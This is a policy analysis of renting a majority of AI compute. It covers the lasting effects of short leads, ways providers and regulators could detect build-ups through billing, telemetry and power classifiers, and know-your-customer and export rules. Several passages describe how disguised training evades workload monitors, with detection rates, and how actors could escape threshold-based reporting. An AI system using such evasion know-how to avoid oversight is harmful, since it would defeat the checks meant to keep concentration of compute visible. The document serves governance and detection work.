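A short lead could have a lasting effect without a feedback loop if the renter used the chips to find one valuable result, which it would keep after returning them. Patel notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. A renter with an equally strong model could easily fit a comparable search into a month, though nobody can know beforehand whether the search will succeed.

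AI developers have already reported discoveries with serious security implications. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

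Because these weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in one program's code, users have to move to different cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, starting with their most critical systems. An attacker who had made the same discovery in secret might therefore have had months or years to exploit it. The newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected.

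It is unclear how much power the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could give anyone. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called them a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but a statement the same day from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies later said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public, which Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took as a strong sign that a general collapse of cryptography was not imminent. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings had already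 unsettled markets.

The companies have not disclosed how much compute the work took, so outsiders can't tell whether a short rental would have been enough. The models were also unreleased, and a renter using open-weight models might have found nothing. But a frontier developer might not need a majority of the world's compute, or any rented compute.

Rivals could recover by making the same discovery or replacing the vulnerable systems. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a fairly short period, so this kind of secret may not stay exclusive for long. The companies are withholding the exact dates, so the gap between their discoveries is unknown. Recovery would not protect secrets that an attacker had already read.

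### A surge of AI labour in a contest or crisis

An actor in an election, a corporate takeover battle or a war may need to be ahead only on the day that settles the outcome. Inference suits a short surge in computing power because a renter can quickly put a working model on new machines and stop paying when the contest ends. The surge might last days or weeks, but the actor would need to prepare well beforehand.

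AI could also affect crises between states. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) covers AI's influence on deterrence, on national resources and on how well states understand and adapt to a changing situation. A short rental would most easily improve understanding, since rented chips can't provide ships or trained soldiers within a month. A government might use a million extra AI copies to analyze intelligence or compare possible responses, while its opponent worked more slowly.

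More AI labour doesn't always produce more influence. Voters have limited attention, so a campaign that sends a thousand times as many messages won't persuade a thousand times as many people. Courts, election officials and military commanders take time to act, and some of their decisions require a human signature. Opponents may have their own AI, and the owner of the chips could disconnect the renter as soon as the renter's purpose became clear.

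Recovery depends more on institutions than on compute. A court can annul an election, shareholders can replace a board, and loyal troops can defeat a coup. If nobody can prove what happened, or the new office-holder controls the courts, the result may last for years after the rental ends. A coup leader who wins quickly may need very little AI afterwards, because soldiers and officials will do much of the work. The crisis route is therefore where a lead of only days could have the greatest consequences, although there is no known case of AI deciding such a contest.

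### Length of lead and likely lasting effect

In the table, "good" evidence means direct observation of the effect, "moderate" means the main step has happened in a related setting, and "weak" means the case rests mostly on theory or analogy.

| Length of lead | Plausible lasting effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Stolen data or money | Moderate: open-weight AI has turned published security fixes into working attacks |
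| Days | A seized office or a changed outcome in a crisis | Weak: coups can succeed quickly, but none is known to have depended on AI |
| Weeks | A secret discovery | Moderate: two developers found cryptographic weaknesses, but the time and compute they needed are unknown |
| Weeks to months | A better model, with an advantage that fades over several months | Good that the weights remain and that rivals catch up; moderate that a short rental would be enough to train it |
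| Months | More customers and revenue | Moderate: Anthropic used rented chips to expand its service, but its rivals can win customers back |
| Months | A self-reinforcing research lead | Weak: AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but forecasters disagree about how far this will go |
| Months, during very rapid acceleration | A decisive advantage over all rivals | Very weak: there is no precedent, and rivals would have to fail to catch up, steal the technology or intervene |

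## Detecting a build-up through compute monitoring

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is renting before the customer can use them. It can probably tell a large training run from inference without reading the customer's data. But it doesn't know what the customer rents elsewhere, so an actor could assemble a very large fleet from several providers without any of them realising. Outsiders have to rely on slower evidence. For example, Epoch AI published its estimates of developers' end-of-2025 fleets in September 2026, seven months after a 30-day rental in January 2026 would have ended.

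### What each observer can find out

| Observer | Information | Typical delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Customer's name, chips and hours billed, network traffic, power draw | None to a few hours | The customer's other providers |
| Market analysts | Rents and waiting times | Days to a month | Who is renting |
| People who follow power and construction records | New data centres and their electrical capacity | Often months before a site opens | A change of tenant at an existing site |
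| Investors and journalists | Large contracts in company filings | A day to several months | Private companies and governments |

Regulatory filings can reveal a rental deal quickly. On 5 June 2026, SpaceX signed an agreement to rent about 110,000 GPUs to Google. By the next day, Reuters had reported the price and the number of GPUs from a filing, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). Google was not due to pay the full rate until October, so its rivals had four months' notice. But SpaceX had to disclose the deal because it was about to sell shares to the public.

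Outsiders can also infer a company's plans from its announced deals. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) mapped Anthropic's compute commitments to estimate its emissions. This method works for new sites, which need land, permits and a power supply, but it would not have revealed Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, a data centre that was already running.

### Identifying a training run without reading the data

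The standard account of what a provider could do is *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024). Providers are generally not allowed to inspect a customer's code or data. They do keep billing records, which a customer can hardly falsify, and they monitor power use and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. Heim and colleagues propose using these records in four steps:

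1. The provider lists the clusters it offers that are large and well connected enough to train a frontier model efficiently. This excludes the vast majority of its customers.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on those clusters and records the readings that each kind of job produces.
3. It uses the records to set thresholds, or to train a classifier that sorts jobs into categories, and tests the result.
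4. It verifies the identity of each customer on such a cluster, asks what the customer plans to run, and compares the answer with the readings. If they disagree or the classifier is unsure, staff investigate.

A large pre-training run should stand out because it keeps tens of thousands of chips busy almost constantly. The chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic enters or leaves the cluster, whereas a cluster used to answer users' questions has to send and receive outside traffic all the time.

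The provider can then estimate the size of the job with the formula used earlier for training runs, taking the number of chips and hours from its billing records and assuming a level of utilisation. It can improve the estimate by measuring utilisation. Even then, the estimate is only an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the cluster between several.

Billing records matter most for detecting a majority, because adding up H100e requires the number and type of chips, whatever they are doing. Classifying workloads becomes useful afterwards, when a regulator wants to know why one customer has so many chips.

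### How well classification works

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95% accurate at telling AI jobs apart, but warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could lead to an innocent customer being reported to a regulator. Later tests have been more accurate.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 162 different jobs on nine types of GPU and took nine basic readings, such as power draw and temperature, once a second. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, ten of which are large training runs, and the same error rate applies to whole jobs. The classifier would find all or nearly all of the ten, but it would also raise about 300 false alarms. If the provider first narrows the search to 50 customers with very large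 clusters, as in the first step of Heim and colleagues' method, it can expect only one or two false alarms.

Disguised training is harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% when the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a method new to the current version. They caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, as a large renter's would be, but never used more than eight GPUs at once. The results also depend on readings that haven't been falsified. A tenant who controls only its own software can't easily falsify the readings, but the owner of the machines might be able to.

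Two other tests don't rely on the chips' own reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into a single H200 and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in the power use of a whole data centre. Chips in a training run typically alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which uses less power. The cycle repeats about once a second, so a meter outside the operator's control can pick it up.

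In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise they found hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they still detected at least 87% of disguised runs within a day. In small experiments, the disguise made training take 93% to 267% more compute. A renter using it on a 30-day lease would therefore get about a quarter to half of the training it had paid for. However, the method has not been tested on measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar cycle can trigger false alarms.

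Monitors can also check whether a job matches what the customer declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a classifier that learns from examples of training with a detector that uses none. A detector of the second kind only has to flag work that doesn't match the declaration, so it might also catch a job nobody had anticipated.

None of these methods solves the problem of inference, because a renter running millions of copies of an existing model can look much like a company serving ordinary customers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to recognise inference used for cyberattacks, while protecting customers' privacy, as an open research question. Low external traffic might suggest that a renter is using the models for its own work, but a company analysing its own documents would produce the same pattern.

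### Adding up the parts

Suppose an actor rents 2 million H100e in late 2026, 100,000 from each of 20 providers. Each provider sees a large but unremarkable customer, renting 0.5% as much compute as the five leading developers use. Even a provider that supplied all 2 million couldn't calculate the actor's share without knowing how much everyone else had.

Ordinary customers already spread their business this way. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes deals with SpaceX, Google and others. To follow such a customer, a regulator or another body that providers trust would have to do the following:

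1. Collect weekly reports from every large provider on the number and type of chips each major customer has, with start and end dates.
2. Combine customers that have the same owner. This depends on how well providers check identities.
3. Remove duplicates. If a tenant sublets its chips, both the tenant and the original provider may report them.
4. Add the chips that each customer owns.
5. Convert everything to H100e and compare the totals for the same dates.

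The last step requires reports on the leading developers as well as on suspicious newcomers, because data on suspicious customers alone would not provide a total to compare their computing power with.

Providers should report both how much computing a customer has done and how fast it can compute. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A run on 40,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer moved the run to a new provider every 30 days, each provider would record only 0.4 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. But each would see that the customer had enough chips to pass the threshold within three months. Heim and colleagues recommend recording both figures for this reason.

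### A simple warning indicator

An analyst without access to providers' records can still follow three series. The first is the largest user's share, *s*, of the compute that the leading developers use. The second is the rentable ratio for a newcomer, *r*. The third is the largest user's own rentable ratio, *r* ÷ (1 − 2*s*). The divisor is 1 − 2*s* because a developer needs outside chips equal to the group's total minus twice its own fleet to reach a majority. When the third ratio is more than 1, the market is deep enough for the largest user to reach a majority.

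| Series | Warning level |
|---|---|
| Largest user's share (*s*) | 40% |
| Largest user's rentable ratio, *r* ÷ (1 − 2*s*) | 0.5 |
| Rise in rent over three months, for the same chip and length of contract | 20% |

One warning would justify asking providers for current figures, and two would justify asking the largest users what they are doing. The warning levels are judgements, set low enough to leave time to respond. At 40%, for example, a developer needs outside chips equal to only a fifth of the group's total.

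The simple model of market impact used earlier to estimate the rent for a majority can also be used to estimate how many chips somebody has taken from the market when rents rise. If users give up 0.5% to 1% of their chips for each 1% rise in rents, a 20% rise means that somebody has taken 9% to 17% of the chips outside the leading developers' fleets. With about 20 million H100e outside those fleets in late 2026, that is 1.7 to 3.3 million. A 20% rise would therefore give warning long before a newcomer reached 20 million, provided it rented on the open market.

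### Running the indicator on Colossus 1

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, announced on 6 May 2026, is a good test because it moved about 300,000 H100e from one leading developer to another within weeks. If the five developers' fleets grew steadily from the end of 2025 to the level projected for the end of 2026, they had about 9 million H100e in early May, of which OpenAI had 30%. Brokers could find almost nothing to rent that spring. The table is based on the assumption that roughly 50,000 H100e were free.

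| Date | Largest user's share | Largest user's rentable ratio | Rise in rent over three months | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 30% | About 0.01 | H100: probably over 20% | Price |
| 6 May, using listed capacity | 30% | About 0.01 | No comparable figure | None from the available data |
| 6 May, including Colossus 1 | 30% | 0.1 to 0.2 | No comparable figure | None from the available data |
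| Late November 2026 | 34% | 0.03 to 0.3 | B200: 48% | Price |

(The March figure assumes that one-year H100 rents, which rose 38% in five months, rose at least as fast towards the end. The higher ratio for May counts the Colossus chips twice because they belonged to a rival.)

Businesses' growing use of AI agents would have triggered the indicator about two months early. The deal itself would not have triggered it, because OpenAI remained the largest user, and Colossus 1 had never been on the open market, so renting it out didn't push up the price. The November warning also depends on the choice of index, since contract prices for some similar chips fell that month.

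Tracking the monthly change in every large user's share would also help. Colossus 1 raised Anthropic's share by about 3 percentage points, while OpenAI's projected share rose by an average of only 0.5 points a month during 2026. A warning threshold of 2 points would have caught the deal on the day it was announced, because SpaceX published the number of GPUs. However, this threshold was chosen with hindsight and needs testing on other deals. If both companies had kept quiet, outsiders would probably have had to wait for SpaceX's share-sale documents. With weekly reports from providers, a regulator could have known about the deal before Anthropic gained access.

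### Lessons from the blockchain attacks

Investigators of blockchain attacks usually worked out what had happened only after the thief had been paid. The price of hashpower jumped as soon as the attack on Ethereum Classic began on 31 July 2020, but the exchange had no reason to connect the jump with its deposits. Bitcoin Gold's defenders stopped an attack that same month because they noticed it early and had a response ready. A compute monitor likewise needs somebody with the authority to call the providers while the rental is still running.

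Bitquery could reconstruct the Ethereum Classic theft because a bug happened to preserve the evidence. AI providers should keep usage records for a year or two after a lease ends, so that investigators can at least establish who had the chips when something went wrong.

The blockchain record also gives good reason to distrust participants' claims about their own size. Qubic claimed a majority of Monero's hashpower when its measured share of blocks averaged 23%. An AI developer might exaggerate its fleet to investors and understate it to a regulator. Rivals are not neutral sources either, and the best-known figure for Anthropic's capacity in 2025 comes from an OpenAI memo. A monitor should compare at least two kinds of evidence, such as power use and cloud bills, and investigate if they imply very different fleet sizes.

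### How monitoring could mislead

Most sudden build-ups will have a commercial explanation. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, recounts that Anthropic had so little capacity before the Colossus deal that it restricted subscribers' use at peak hours. Anthropic's later deals also followed a surge in demand for its products, according to The Information. A regulator that treated every such deal as an attempt at dominance would soon lose the providers' cooperation. But a developer can move chips from serving customers to research, so a real product launch doesn't rule out another purpose. The regulator could ask whether customer traffic grew along with the developer's supply of chips, and check again after a few weeks.

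Commercial secrecy is a problem because a weekly list of who rents what computing power would be extremely valuable to competitors. Providers might accept letting one body see the exact figures and publish only the total and whether anyone has crossed a warning level. That body would be an attractive target for spies.

A reporting scheme limited to the five American hyperscalers would be relatively easy to run and would cover most of the world's AI compute. Other owners had too few chips by late 2026 for a newcomer to gain a majority undetected. They had enough, in principle, for OpenAI to obtain the extra capacity it needed undetected, although contracts with existing customers would make that very difficult.

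Reports about customers would not reveal a build-up by the provider itself. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX earns more than half its revenue from renting compute to those two companies. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that SpaceX has been Nvidia's largest customer since mid-2026 and will receive 20% to 40% of Nvidia's NVL72 racks next year. The article describes SpaceX as buying far more than it needs. If its tenants left, SpaceX could build up undetected by keeping the chips for its own models. To detect this, providers would have to report their own use too, and outsiders would need evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as records of chip deliveries or readings from a separate power meter.

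### Reporting by the chips themselves

Chips could report where they are without relying on the data centre's paperwork. Nvidia announced a tool for this, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covers over 100,000 data centre GPUs, and Nvidia will require it for neoclouds outside the United States. Even if all 100,000 were Blackwell chips, they would make up less than 1% of the world's running AI compute.

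The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location checking. The options include inspections, statements from companies and a signal the chip sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the account.

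Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill also allows "periodic" inspections, which Rehman argues should be random or made at very short notice so that nobody can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection follows from the quoted text.

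The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but not yet law. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Faisal described the chairman as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and expected the text within days.

Location checks are meant to stop smuggling and would help only a little with detecting a rented majority. A chip's location doesn't reveal who is renting it, and Colossus 1's GPUs stayed in place when it changed hands. The committee's version could improve estimates of how much compute other countries have, but it covers only chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, not those that stay in the United States.

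Chips that also reported what kind of work they were doing would be more useful. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this would require readings that the owner can't alter, a signed channel to carry them to the regulator, and protection against anyone replacing the monitoring software. A regulator would still have to match the readings with the provider's records to learn the tenant's name.

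## Checking what know-your-customer rules would catch

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to establish who its customer is, who owns the customer and, in some schemes, what the customer is doing. The United States has applied such a rule to AI chips abroad since 19 November 2026. A foreign data centre needs a licence to let a Chinese company use as few as 758 H100s. An American developer could rent a million without one, because the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters and sets no limit on how much compute a customer controls.

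### The steps of a customer check

Banks developed KYC checks to keep criminals from opening accounts under false names. A compute provider can follow much the same steps. Suppose a little-known company in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 B200s, equivalent to nearly 5,000 H100s.

1. Threshold: the provider decides whether the order is large enough to check. A student renting one GPU for an afternoon isn't worth investigating, but 2,000 B200s are.
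2. Identity: the provider confirms that the company exists and that the person placing the order works for it.
3. Ownership: the provider traces the company's shareholders until it reaches the people or the parent company in control.
4. Purpose: the provider asks what the chips are for. It can later check the answer with the workload classification described earlier.
5. Report: if the customer meets conditions set by law, the provider tells the government.
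6. Refusal: the provider declines the order, or cuts the customer off if the problem appears later.

Establishing who owns a customer is usually the hardest step, because a company can have a parent company in one country, that parent's owner in another and nominee shareholders in a third. A refused customer can try another provider, and if that provider doesn't know about the refusal and its own check misses the problem, the refusal has only delayed the customer by a few days.

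### Earlier proposals

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to make providers keep records on customers capable of training frontier models and report the high-risk ones. They argued that renting gives a government finer control than selling, because a provider can limit a customer's compute and suspend access at any time, which a seller can't do after selling a chip. They also proposed a threshold that would change as AI developed, and hoped the scheme would give warning of sudden advances. Of the proposals described here, theirs comes closest to addressing a rented majority.

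President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted parts of this approach. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic or 100,000 in 16-bit. The reporting requirement applied to American companies too, so it would have given the government some view of domestic concentration. But a company with 40,000 H100s in each of ten data centres would have had 400,000 without passing the cluster threshold.

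In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have ordered a provider to restrict or close certain accounts. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. The revocation removed the main legal basis for the reporting requirement, but the identity checks rested on an older order, from January 2021.

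| Measure | Threshold | Approximate size in H100s | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, training runs | 10^26 operations | 33,000 for 90 days at 40% utilisation | Developers |
| 2023 order, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000 | Companies with a large cluster |
| January 2024 proposal, identity checks | None | Any number | Foreign customers of American clouds |
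| November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | Foreign data centres serving customers from listed countries |

### How Chinese companies rented abroad

Until November 2026, American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips but not the rental of computing power through the cloud. Guidance of 31 May 2026 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, confirms that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the different treatment of renting to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the agency concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls,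 a position it repeated in 2014.

Chinese companies made use of this. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai company INF Tech had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had gained access to most of a Japanese company's 15,000 Blackwell chips. If each chip counts as about 2.4 H100e, the Indonesian cluster was about seven times the new threshold and the Japanese one almost fifty times.

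The most prominent case in 2026 was Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that it is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (CNA, 2026) presents the new restrictions as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used.

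### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and the agency is taking comments afterwards. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the official term.) Anyone exporting or re-exporting advanced chips, or transferring them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the countries under a US arms embargo and includes China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran.

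Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

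12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide at most 757 H100s without a licence or, in newer hardware, just over four racks of 72 GB200s each.

This is a low threshold for a large company, but a customer who stays below it can still do useful work. In a little over seven months, 757 H100s running at 40% utilisation could perform as many operations as went into training Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open-weight model discussed earlier.

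The threshold applies to linked data centres as well as single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 500 H100s in one building and 500 in the next and running them together. A customer could still rent 757 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres, which would work poorly for training a large model but would be workable for running one.

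It is less clear how to count several small customers. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups is over the limit if their use counts together, but far below it if each start-up counts separately. Morrison Foerster lists how the rule adds up compute among the main issues for the industry to raise in its comments.

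A later change of use also requires a licence. Suppose a Malaysian data centre imports 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses the contract and rents the chips to a company in Shanghai. The owner or operator would need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The requirement still applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made server.

Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The agency will decide applications case by case. Comments are due by 19 January, so operators may have only four weeks between then and the licence deadline.

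Commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt because the agency believes they don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips could be training a language model hours later, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency considers likely smuggling routes. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

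The rule depends on "knowledge". In American export law, that includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding the facts, but an operator whom a customer has skilfully deceived may still lack it. The rule also controls only chips that leave the United States or are put to a different use in another country. Read literally, it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, because nobody exports the chips.

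The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the operators on that point, so the agency may find it easier to enforce the rule for new rentals than to punish old ones.

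### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

The Remote Access Security Act would extend the government's export-control powers to remote access, giving the agency a firmer legal basis than a rule based on the movement of chips. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Wiley reports that American export controls still left remote access open until the new rule, so the act had not become law by November. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, also mentions a bill pending in the Senate. A provider should check the final text of the annual defence bill for new chip controls.

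Like the November rule, the act targets foreign users. It would make it easier to stop a Chinese company from renting in Texas, but an American developer could still rent as much as it liked.

The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers, wherever they are based, to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 operations. The rule doesn't require cloud companies to report their customers, and a renter running millions of copies of an existing model has no new training run to declare.

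Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. The permits help against smuggling but do not cover remote use. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government expects the country's data centres to follow the new American rule. Because nearly all leading AI chips depend on American technology, one country's customer check can apply in much of the world.

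### Four renters under the rule

Suppose four customers each want a million H100e for 30 days, with 100,000 in each of ten existing data centres outside the United States. Each site would provide about 132 times the threshold.

The first is a company with its headquarters in Beijing. Every operator would need a licence to rent to it, which the agency could refuse. To stay below the threshold, the company would have to spread the million H100e over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres, so the rule is a serious obstacle to a very large rental. It is much weaker against a small one, because forty sites below the threshold would give the company about 30,000 H100e, enough to run many copies of an open-weight model.

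The second is an American frontier developer. It passes the identity and ownership checks immediately, and the November rule requires no licence for its use of the chips. If the operators needed new chips in one of the five listed countries, the exemption for American companies could apply, and the monthly reports might give the government some information about the build-up. But the reports would cover shipments, and this developer is renting chips that have already arrived.

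The third is the government of a country allied with the United States. The country isn't in Country Group D:5, so its government can also rent existing chips without a licence. New chips for one of the five countries would need a licence, because the exemption covers only American companies. Otherwise the allied government is in the same position as the developer, even though it might have an army and a reason to keep the rental secret.

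The last renter is a shell company registered in Singapore. If its ultimate parent is in Beijing, the law treats it like the first, provided the operators discover the connection. The rule requires them to look for direct and indirect ownership or control, and an unknown company paying in advance for 100,000 H100e should make any operator suspicious. If the shell belongs to a rich individual in Europe or to the American developer, truthfully disclosing its owner wouldn't trigger the rule.

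| Renter | Licence needed to use the chips? | What would reveal the size of the whole rental? |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in Beijing | Yes | Licence applications from the operators |
| American frontier developer | No | Nothing in the rule |
| Allied government | No | Nothing in the rule |
| Shell company with a parent in Beijing | Yes, if the operators know about the parent | Licence applications, if they discover it |
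| Shell company with a parent in an unlisted country | No | Nothing in the rule |

An existing AI developer is the most important case for a rented majority. OpenAI needed much less extra compute to reach a majority than any newcomer would, and it would pass every identity check. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 would also have passed, since SpaceX knew who its customer was.

The rule may even have made a large rental slightly easier for everyone else, because the data centres that lost customers to it needed to replace them.

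### Identity checks at hashpower marketplaces

Hashpower marketplaces are the obvious place to look for evidence that identity checks deter attackers. NiceHash, the marketplace linked to several of the 2020 attacks, now asks customers to verify their identity. The European Union's fifth anti-money-laundering directive required member states to make companies that hold cryptocurrency for others check their customers from January 2020. NiceHash is based in Slovenia and seems to fit that description, but the attacks on Ethereum Classic came more than six months later, so either the checks did not yet cover the attacker or they did not stop the attacks.

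Well-documented thefts with rented hashpower have become rarer since 2020. Attackers did rewrite parts of the Firo and Bitcoin SV ledgers in 2021, but it is unclear whether they rented the hashpower. Identity checks do not deserve all the credit for the decline. Exchanges also began to wait longer before accepting deposits, and Ethereum Classic changed its rules. When Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, many of its miners moved to Ethereum Classic, which made that network much harder to overpower. No study seems to have separated these causes.

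An identity check would probably have helped most after the Ethereum Classic theft, when NiceHash could have given the police a name. NiceHash could hardly have refused the order on the basis of a passport, because an order for all the hashpower on offer looks the same whether the buyer intends to mine honestly or in secret. A thief who expected to be named might have abandoned the attack or used a stolen identity.

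The risk of being identified doesn't deter someone who acts openly. Qubic announced its campaign against Monero in advance and recruited miners under its own name. A frontier developer that rented a majority of AI compute would also act openly, and probably legally.

### Objections to customer checks

The cost of the check itself is a weak objection for large rentals. At the late-November price of $2.95 an hour per H100, a customer renting 758 H100s pays about $1.6 million a month. If a thorough ownership check costs $10,000, that is about 0.6% of the first month's rent. Checking every customer who rents a single GPU would cost far more relative to the rent, which is a good reason to have a threshold.

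Excluding customers costs much more than checking them. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects depending on Chinese demand are now at risk. Other tenants will take some of the capacity, since rents were still high in November. But a data centre designed for one large customer may have to offer a discount to replace that customer, and its lenders may not be willing to wait until it finds a replacement.

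Providers may also refuse customers they could legally serve. According to Morales, Nvidia warned that its customers could be sued for serving Chinese clients. An operator unsure how to count linked data centres or small customers might turn away every Chinese company, including a hospital that wants 50 GPUs. Clearer counting rules would reduce this problem, and the comment period gives the agency a chance to write them.

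Privacy is a stronger objection to the January 2024 proposal than to the November rule. The proposal would have required American cloud providers to collect identity details from all their foreign customers, however small, creating large stores of personal data that reveal very little about AI. The November rule concerns companies that use hundreds of chips, and a provider can establish who owns a company without reading its files. Asking customers what they use the chips for is more intrusive because an honest answer may reveal a product before its launch. The provider could keep the details private and report only a broad category, such as training or serving customers, unless the regulator has a specific reason to ask for more.

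Critics also warn that business will move abroad. This would be a serious problem for a rule that covered only American cloud companies, since customers could switch to foreign ones. The November rule applies to the chips wherever they are, so customers can't avoid it by using a data centre in another country. They could avoid it by using Chinese chips, but Huawei's share of the market was still small at the end of 2025. The rule could become easier to avoid over time, because every restriction gives foreign companies another reason to buy chips that the United States doesn't control. A rule that treated all customers alike might give them less reason to switch than one aimed at particular countries, especially if other governments had helped to write it.

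### What a rule aimed at concentration would need

A rule to prevent a rented majority would have to set its trigger as a share of total compute, because a fixed number of chips goes out of date quickly. At the end of 2026, 758 H100s are only about 0.004% of the compute that the five leading developers use. If all five double their fleets, their shares stay the same, so that growth alone doesn't require any of them to file.

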